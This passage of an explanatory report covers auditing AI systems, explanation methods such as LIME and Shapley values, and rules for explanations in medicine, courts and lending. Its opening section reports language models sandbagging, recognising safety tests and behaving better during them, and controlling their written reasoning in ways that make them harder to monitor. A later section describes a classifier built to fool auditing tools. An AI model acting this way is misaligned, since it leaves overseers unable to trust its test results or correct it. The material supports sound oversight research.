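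None of the experiments above tests that situation. The behaviours in AuditBench depend on topics an auditor could think to raise, such as regulation, citations or the user's employer. Its internal tools also mostly read activations, which depend on the prompt, so they might miss a mechanism that no prompt had triggered. The probes that detected a planted trigger more than 99 percent of the time have the same limitation, because someone had to supply prompts containing the trigger.

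Queries may also fail to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. If a model can solve a problem but gives the answers of a weaker model, an auditor can't tell from its outputs alone whether it is sandbagging or really is weaker. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### Looking for evaluation awareness

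Developers already use internal access to study evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in use, much as Volkswagen's cars did. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, and anyone who can read that reasoning can count how often they do so. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more than earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

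Counting remarks in which a model says it is being tested misses any model that recognises a test without writing about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the best the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The internal method has three steps:

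1. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in whether they present a situation as real or fictional. The average difference between the activations gives a direction associated with tests. Sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations provide further directions.
2. They measure how strongly these directions appear while the model goes through a safety test.
3. They run the test again while subtracting the directions from the activations, and see whether the model behaves worse.

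*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic ran this experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model wrote less often that it was being tested, and it sometimes misbehaved more. Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models. Two commentaries on its system cards, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* and the notes *Evaluation Awareness*, describe the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

| Model | Effect of suppressing awareness of the test |
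|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Misaligned responses sometimes increased |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Modestly more cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, little change elsewhere |
| Claude Mythos Preview | More cooperation with misuse, little change in deception or power-seeking |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Slightly more effect on deception than in earlier models, but still modest |

Even with its test awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did in ordinary tests. On this evidence, test awareness makes these models look somewhat safer than they are but does not account for most of their good behaviour.

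Both the increases and the lack of change elsewhere are hard to interpret. Anthropic suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises attempts at misuse. A request for help with a crime looks suspicious whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal, so removing the suspicion could make the model easier to fool in real use as well as in tests. thezvi thinks this should not be hard to test. One way would be to check whether the same directions appear in the activations when actual users attempt misuse.

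Where behaviour did not change, the suppression may not have worked. In Opus 4.6, it made the model write less about tests but had much less effect on awareness the model didn't put into words, which is the kind auditors most need internal methods to detect.

### How much awareness changes behaviour

Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 are more recent, but they do not include the size of the effect. An investigator with interpretability tools examined records of the model's safety tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connected awareness of the test to a definite choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 percent of the records, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

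In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how evaluation awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior. In the tests that make up the 43 percent, suspicion could have made the model behave better, worse, or only slightly differently. The figure also depends on how accurate the internal readings are, which nobody can check directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

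Other researchers have measured the effect without internal access, by changing the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with a tempting shortcut that counts as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the figure only from 57 to 53 percent. The work covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

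OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got different results in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in actual use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results significantly, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right or wrong.

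The two findings may be compatible. The line peralice added revealed that the benchmark was about behaviour, so Fable 5.2 may have responded more to the purpose of the test than to the fact of being tested. Suppressing a direction that separates real from fictional situations could then miss much of the effect, because a model could still respond to a test's apparent purpose even if it no longer treated the scenario as artificial.

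OpenAI's results also mean that a tester can't assume evaluation awareness always makes a model look safer. The models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly had the largest gaps between their behavior in tests and in use. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would heed in ordinary work.

Hsu and Arnesen could measure these gaps only because they had records of actual use to compare with the tests. An auditor with only the model's weights could not have measured them.

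### Planted flaws and natural ones

Nobody planted the awareness in these models, so researchers who study it have no ground truth. Tests with planted flaws do have one, but those flaws may be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise on their own.

These experiments probably favour internal tools in some ways. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model on one narrow behaviour, and earlier work by Minder and colleagues shows that such training changes a small part of the model's internals in a way people can interpret. In that earlier work, an AI agent that compared activations from before and after the training inferred the subject of the training significantly better than agents that could only ask the model questions. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might not leave such a compact trace.

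The stroke models probably favour auditing by queries, because their flaws were large and belonged to three kinds that the prompt described. The auditor missed only the smallest reversal. A natural fault could be a moderate error for patients with some unexpected combination of five conditions, which would be much harder to find by trying combinations.

How a behaviour is planted in a model can matter as much as the auditor's tools. Across all the tools in AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with an unintended fault. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways.

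Developers could get closer to natural conditions by keeping old versions of models whose faults were discovered in use, and giving them to auditors who haven't heard about the faults. This would provide a partial ground truth without anyone having to plant faults. But the collection would contain only faults that somebody had noticed, so it would still leave out the ones that are hardest to find.

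## Explaining decisions in medicine, courts and lending

The auditors in those experiments were looking for faults in a whole system. A doctor with a risk score on her screen, or a man whose loan application has just failed, wants an explanation of a single decision. People use the word "explanation" for at least three needs:

- A clinician who receives advice needs to judge whether it is right for this patient, sometimes within minutes.
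- A person contesting a decision needs to know whether it rested on correct facts and acceptable reasons, and what would have changed it.
- A developer needs to find errors that recur across many cases, including cases nobody has complained about.

One explanation rarely meets all three. If a bank tells an applicant that her debts are £1,000 too high, she can check the figure and decide what to pay off, but the bank's developers can't tell from it whether the system misjudges self-employed people.

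Many scoring systems produce a number without reasons, so engineers use a separate method to explain the number afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). The two best-known methods, LIME and Shapley values, can work entirely from queries to the scoring system.

### LIME and Shapley values

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It explains one output by fitting a simple formula to the system's behaviour on similar inputs:

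1. The program makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by changing some of the facts about a patient.
2. It runs the system on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results. The coefficients of this sum are the explanation.

Suppose a hospital program outputs 1 to flag a patient as high-risk and 0 otherwise, based on two risk factors, A and B, and a particular patient has both. One version flags patients who have A and B, and another flags patients who have A or B. If LIME weights all four combinations of factors equally, the best-fitting formula gives each factor a coefficient of 0.5 for both versions. If each factor that differs from the patient's cuts a combination's weight to a quarter, the coefficients become 0.8 for "A and B" and 0.2 for "A or B". The explanation therefore depends on a setting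 the analyst chooses, and the program does not determine which setting is right.

Shapley values come from a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In the version for machine learning, the inputs are the team. The method starts from a baseline case, adds the patient's actual values one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the output. The order matters, so the method averages over all possible orders:

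contribution of factor i = average over orders of [f(earlier factors and i) − f(earlier factors)]

With a baseline patient who has neither factor, the calculation for the two programs is:

| | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| A added first, then B | A adds 0, B adds 1 | A adds 1, B adds 0 |
| B added first, then A | B adds 0, A adds 1 | B adds 1, A adds 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |
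| Output if the patient loses one factor | 0 | 1 |

Identical Shapley values can therefore describe programs that respond differently to the same change. A doctor who cures the patient of A will remove the flag under "A and B" but not under "A or B", and nothing in the explanation reveals which program she has. (Even where the flag disappears, the patient's real risk may not have changed, because the values describe the program and not the disease.)

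The values also depend on the baseline. If the baseline patient for the "A or B" program already has A, the output starts at 1 and both factors get zero. The number of combinations doubles with every input, so a model with 25 inputs has about 34 million. The software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

Shapley values add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for a case and its baseline output. SHAP, the usual software for calculating them, is popular among lenders, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026).

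A counterfactual explanation instead gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision. It distinguishes the two programs, because a patient with both factors has to lose only one under "A and B" but both under "A or B". It is also easy to check by running the system on the changed case. This makes it better suited to someone contesting a decision, although the smallest change may not be the easiest for that person to make.

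### Explanations that do not match the system

When a model makes a decision about an image, the explanation is often a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A faithful heat map should have changed completely. Some methods' maps did, but other methods still produced nearly the same map, apparently because they mostly trace edges in the image.

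Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a developer can deliberately deceive both explanation methods. They built a classifier that judged real defendants by race alone. LIME and SHAP query a system with altered copies of a case, many of which don't resemble any real person. A second classifier recognised these copies and switched the system to a harmless rule, which LIME then reported as the basis for its decisions. SHAP was also deceived, though less easily. Volkswagen's software similarly changed its behaviour when it detected a test. An auditor with access to the code could have seen the switch.

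Later work suggests that bad implementations and dishonest developers are not the only causes of the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that, for flexible models such as neural networks, a broad class of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than guessing on some simple questions, such as whether a slightly higher input would raise the output. The two-factor programs are a small example of how this can happen. Someone with a specific question about a model can often get a better answer by querying the model on exactly that question.

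In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal faults that nobody suspected. They trained image models to rely on planted false clues, such as a visible tag or a slight blur. The explanations could expose a visible clue to someone who already suspected it. They were of little use when the analyst did not know what to look for, especially if the clue was something like blur, whose location a heat map can't mark.

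Language models can explain their own decisions, but these explanations have a similar weakness. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and almost never mentioned the pattern when they explained their choices.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough in form that a person can follow the actual calculation. The argument has five main premises:

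1. A post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the system perfectly, it could replace the system. If it matches 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user can't tell which.
2. An explanation can match the outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American data, so a formula based on race may imitate a system that never uses race.
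3. A black box is hard to combine with outside information, because the user doesn't know what it has already counted.
4. Complicated systems invite mistakes in use. With 130 entries per person and a 1 percent chance of a typing error in each, about 73 percent of forms contain at least one error.
5. When the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure, simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones.

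Premise 1 supports the conclusion less than it seems to. A summary can leave things out and still be true, and a counterfactual can be exactly right about one case. The premise does apply well to LIME, whose formula stands in for the whole system near the case being explained. Premises 3 and 4 are partly about secrecy and long forms, which a public black box with a shorter form could avoid. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on premise 5. If a black box saved many more lives than any readable model, a hospital could reasonably accept imperfect explanations.

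Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as three rules that an algorithm called CORELS found. These predict an arrest within two years if the defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
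- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can check them in a minute and point out a wrong age or an offence that isn't his. He could also object that one rule treats young men differently from young women, a difference that would be hard to notice in a secret formula.

This comparison is stronger evidence about secrecy than about complexity. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning and that, judging by its documentation, people could probably follow the model if the company published it. COMPAS's accuracy is also easy to match. In 2018 Dressel and Farid found that it was about 65 percent accurate on the Florida data, and that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did slightly better. A judge could read that whole formula,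 but its predictions would still be wrong about one time in three.

COMPAS also shows what outputs alone can establish. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not arrested again, the system had rated 45 percent of black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. ProPublica also fitted a formula that included race and inferred that COMPAS depended on it. Rudin rejects that inference, by premise 2. But the difference in error rates doesn't depend on any assumption about COMPAS's formula. The difference doesn't by itself show that COMPAS is unfair, because when two groups have different rates of rearrest, an imperfect score generally can't have equal error rates for both groups and also correspond to the same likelihood of rearrest in each.

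Rudin proposes a rule that nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The milder rule seems easier to defend, since it would produce the evidence needed to apply the stricter one.

### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for reading a model comes from a 1990s pneumonia project, which Rich Caruana and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

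Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. A model that sent them home because of this pattern would have taken away the treatment that was saving them. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use the network.

Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because in those records the prediction was right. It would have become wrong only when the hospitals started to act on it. A trial could have revealed this, but some patients might have died as a result.

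Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model, called a generalised additive model, that was about as accurate as the best black boxes. It calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes such models as highly interpretable if they are simple enough, because each input has a curve showing how it affects the output. A doctor can see that the asthma term lowers the predicted risk and ask the developers to change it. Deleting asthma from the data would be less safe, because the model could learn the same pattern from related facts.

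Anyone who thought to check asthma could also have found this rule by using the neural network to score the same patient with and without asthma. Similar queries revealed reversed risk factors in the audit of stroke models. A readable model helps most with the patterns nobody thinks to check, provided someone looks at every term.

### Whether accuracy suffers

Recent benchmarks give mixed support to premise 5. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who died (or defaulted) than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

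| Task | Readable models | Black boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Death within six months of a stroke | 0.794 | 0.789 to 0.792 |
| Loan default, 15 percent of borrowers defaulting | 0.716 | 0.770 to 0.783 |
| Loan default, 0.25 percent defaulting | 0.689 | 0.683 to 0.718 |

The stroke figures come from Liu and Yang, who trained logistic regression, an additive model, boosted trees and neural networks on the same patients. The logistic regression and the additive model, which people can read directly, predicted no worse than the others.

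The loan figures come from Baesens and colleagues, who compared logistic regression with CatBoost (a collection of decision trees) and TabPFN-3, a network already trained on many other tables of data. When defaults were fairly common, TabPFN-3 ranked about 7 more of every 100 pairs of borrowers correctly than logistic regression did, a difference that would matter to a large lender. But the benchmark doesn't test the strongest version of Rudin's claim, because logistic regression is the most basic readable model and the benchmark included no additive models with flexible curves.

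It also shows how much depends on what a lender measures. Across the 14 sets of loans in the main benchmark, logistic regression's average prediction was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual default rate, with overestimates and underestimates offsetting each other. TabPFN-3 underestimated the rate in all 14 sets, by an average of 1.4 points. A bank that used its raw predictions to decide how much money to set aside for defaults would set aside too little, though a separate adjustment can correct this.

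TabPFN-3's predictions would also be unusually hard to explain to a rejected applicant. The model processes the records of past borrowers together with the new application in one pass, rather than fitting a formula to the bank's data, so part of the reason for a refusal may lie in other people's records.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested an additive model with flexible curves on 300 datasets from many fields. It ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. For 40 datasets, they also left whole regions of the data out of training and tested on those regions, much as a hospital might receive a kind of patient it has rarely seen. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading black box.

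However, this model is hard to read in practice. It has a curve for each input and a surface for each pair of inputs, so a model with 25 inputs has 25 curves and 300 surfaces. Few doctors would examine them all, and a dangerous one could go unnoticed. The versions that used only single inputs were less accurate on some datasets, so accuracy and readability did conflict there.

Benchmarks may also understate the value of reading a model. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Reading the models led the team to correct faults in the data, which improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to additive models and then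 to more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step.

Premise 5 is weakest for images, sound and free text, where a single pixel or word means little. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy.

### Trusting a system because it has passed its tests

The philosopher Alex John London defends the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors often rely on evidence that a treatment is effective without knowing how it works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, and they still can't fully explain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Insisting on explanations from AI could mean giving up a more accurate system, which would leave some patients worse off.

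Explanations in medicine can be persuasive but wrong. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a large randomised trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods can help developers understand a system in general, but can't reassure anyone about a particular patient, and that thorough testing is a better safeguard. A heat map may show that one part of a lung influenced a network's diagnosis, but the doctor still has to guess what the network detected there and whether that was a good reason for the diagnosis. People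 tend to assume the explanation they would have given themselves.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) set out four kinds of support for trusting an algorithm without transparency: verification and validation, tests of whether results hold up when assumptions change, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They also argue that a reliable output does not settle what a doctor should do, because that also depends on the patient's values. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) extend the case to finance and criminal justice. They want independent bodies to validate systems before and after release, but warn that validation must not become an excuse for secrecy where an explanation would be practical.

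These arguments are convincing about which evidence matters most to a patient, but the comparison with drugs sets a demanding standard. Drug trials measure whether patients do better, whereas most tests of medical AI measure only whether its predictions match old records. The pneumonia model would have passed such a test. A drug is also the same substance in every hospital, while a program's accuracy can change from one hospital to the next.

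### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but it kept the model's details secret, and outsiders had published little about the model's performance.

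In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alarm threshold they studied, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, although it raised an alarm on 18 percent of all stays. Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

The Michigan researchers discovered this without needing the formula, by comparing the model's scores with what happened to the patients, so the case supports London's emphasis on testing. It also shows that people can believe for years that a system is reliable before anyone independent checks it. A hospital that uses the reliability argument needs results from its own patients or very similar ones, not only the seller's figures.

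Testing alone did not show why the sepsis model failed, but its inputs helped explain the failure. They included orders for antibiotics, which doctors often give when they already suspect an infection, and some of the model's apparent skill came from these signs of the doctors' own suspicions. When a later study from Michigan counted only predictions made before clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did about as well as chance.

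### How explanations affect the people who read them

A faithful explanation does not always improve a decision. Experiments suggest that its effect depends a good deal on whether it helps the reader check the answer.

In their paper on LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested whether explanations help developers spot a faulty model. They trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background and showed its results to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted it at first, but only three did after LIME highlighted the snow. These conditions were close to the best for an explanation, because the fault was easy to see and the students had time to think.

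Clinicians benefited much less in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023). They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients who had trouble breathing, with and without advice from an AI model. Some of the models were deliberately biased; one tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

| Help from the AI | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73 percent |
|---|---|
| Good model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
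| Good model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

With the heat maps, clinicians regained only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased advice, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most did not recognise from the highlighted areas that the model was using the wrong evidence.

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were on their own. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the person and AI together more accurate than showing only how confident the AI was.

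Readable models do not solve this by themselves either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see a simple formula were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them from the unusual apartment. Rudin's case for readable models is therefore stronger for developers and for people contesting a decision than for users in a hurry.

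A maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggests that explanations help when they make an AI's answers easier to check. People relied too much on wrong answers when checking would have taken a lot of effort, but less so when the explanation made a difficult maze quick to check. A sentence in a patient's notes that supports a diagnosis may help in the same way, because a doctor can read it and decide, whereas a list of Shapley values gives her nothing comparable to check.

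### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. But the official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against her. A notice listing A and B would therefore be acceptable for either of the two programs described earlier.

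In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued two circulars warning lenders that using a complex model did not excuse them from giving specific reasons for their decisions. Lenders also could not choose the closest reason on a sample form if the real one was different. On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, as PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) show. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the regulation and not the circulars.

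According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau has since removed the regulation's "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than another, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The rule making this change took effect on 21 July 2026, and its main changes do not concern notices to applicants. A rejected borrower can still get reasons for her own refusal, but those reasons won't show whether a model refuses one group too often, and the rule removes one of the legal grounds for challenging such a pattern.

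### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that used the system, not the one that built it, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out.

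The right applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include several in policing and the courts. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that assessing people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. Software that diagnoses patients usually falls under a different annex that covers regulated products such as medical devices, so Article 86 generally doesn't give patients the right to have a diagnosis explained.

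It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 became applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July (Cooley, 2026). The text published by the Council of the EU leaves Article 86 unchanged but postpones the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. A rejected applicant might therefore have a right that depends on a classification not yet in force. Systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

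The General Data Protection Regulation entitles Europeans to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Rudin complained that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the system. The EU's Court of Justice partly settled this in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. This favours counterfactual explanations over approximations such as LIME, which produce a formula that was not used to make the decision.

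American defendants have much less to rely on. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing even though the defendant could not examine the formula. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits and said the score must not determine the sentence.

### Software that a clinician can check

In American law, whether medical software needs oversight depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, and so is not regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions. One is that it must be meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on them. Another excludes any software that analyses medical images, so the chest X-ray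 program from the earlier example would be a device even if it gave clear reasons for its recommendations.

The current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that the agency revised in January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sees it as keeping many existing policies and not as a fundamental move towards deregulation. The guidance is not binding, but it describes what the agency expects a clinician to receive:

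- the intended users and patients, and the information the software needs
- a plain-language summary of the method
- a description of the data behind it, so that she can judge whether her patients are similar
- the results of clinical studies, including groups for which the software is untested or unreliable
- facts about this patient that bear on the recommendation, including missing or unexpected values

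Most of this list concerns how developers built and tested the software. FDA also says that clinicians benefit from understanding how the logic applied to their patient. But it recommends the same kind of information however complex or secret the software is, and it does not require the weights or a readable model. In effect, the agency asks for a modest explanation and much of what London and Ghassemi recommend.

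Time matters as well, because FDA does not think that a clinician facing an urgent decision can properly review the basis of a recommendation. It also warns that people in a hurry rely too heavily on automated advice. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce its device requirements against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, if the program meets the other conditions. A program that predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours stays under its oversight. By the same reasoning, a sepsis alarm would remain a device even with a perfect explanation. A product that fails the test is not banned, but the agency can require the manufacturer to provide evidence of safety and effectiveness instead of leaving each doctor to judge the advice.

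## What regulators and outside assessors can inspect

A manufacturer seeking a regulator's approval for a product usually has many kinds of evidence, such as test results and design documents, but none of them is complete. An assurance case organises this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author divides this broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support, so an assessor can see what each piece of evidence is for and what is missing.

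### An assurance case for a triage model

Suppose a model reads a nurse's notes and a patient's vital signs on arrival at an emergency department, then labels the patient "urgent" or "can wait". The company's main claim is that the model is acceptably safe when trained nurses use it for adults in one particular department. It might divide this into five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence from behaviour | Evidence from the internals, logs or development | Gap |
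|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses at most 1 percent of urgent patients | 5 misses among 1,200 urgent patients in last year's records | Training records show that none of these patients was in the training data | The records omit patients who went home and fell ill elsewhere |
| No group of patients does much worse | Results by age, sex and need for an interpreter | Number of patients from each group in the training data | Some groups are too small to measure |
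| The label depends on the patient's condition, not on signs that a doctor is already worried | Labels for the same patient with and without an order for antibiotics | Changing that information in the activations and watching the label | Covers only the signs somebody thought of |
| Nurses notice when the model is wrong | A trial that includes some deliberately wrong labels | Logs of how often nurses overrule the model | Nurses may become less careful after months of correct labels |
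| The hospital runs the version the company tested | The same 500 cases get the same labels every week | A checksum of the weights matches the tested version | Neither check detects a change in the patients |

Five misses among 1,200 patients give a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.9 percent on the miss rate, just within the limit in the first claim. An assessor could not have calculated this figure from the weights. The training records still matter, because a model trained on these patients' records might have memorised the answers. For the second claim, suppose only 40 urgent patients needed an interpreter and the model missed none of them. The upper bound for this group would be about 7 percent, so the model could be missing far more of these patients than the company's limit allows.

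Internal evidence is most useful for the last claim. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if even one weight in the file changes. Comparing two checksums takes a second and is much more conclusive than the weekly test.

An assessor also has to ask whether the five claims are enough. The table omits what nurses do when the computers are down, for example. People who write assurance cases usually want them to succeed, so they can easily miss such omissions. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before but had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

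### Standards for aircraft, cars and medical devices

Aviation, car and medical rules ask for different mixtures of evidence about products that contain machine learning.

In aviation, the coverage targets in DO-178C mean little for a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed an approach called learning assurance, described most fully in a 2024 concept paper. The developer defines the conditions in which the network will operate, shows that the training data cover them, documents the training, and tests the trained network on separate data. Engineers often compress a network to fit an aircraft's computer, so the developer also has to test the version that will fly. The paper covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them, but not networks that keep learning in flight. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning this approach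 into formal specifications. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for the development process, ARP6983/ED-324.

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends two older standards, one on faults and one on hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Carmakers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component and its datasets, analyse how errors could arise, and present an assurance argument. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, is based on a safety case. It lists what the case must address but sets no required number of test miles or maximum crash rate. It also calls for an independent assessment and for continuing measurements from real driving to check whether the argument's assumptions still hold. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the regulator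 often examines a system closely only after something has gone wrong, as with Waymo and the school buses.

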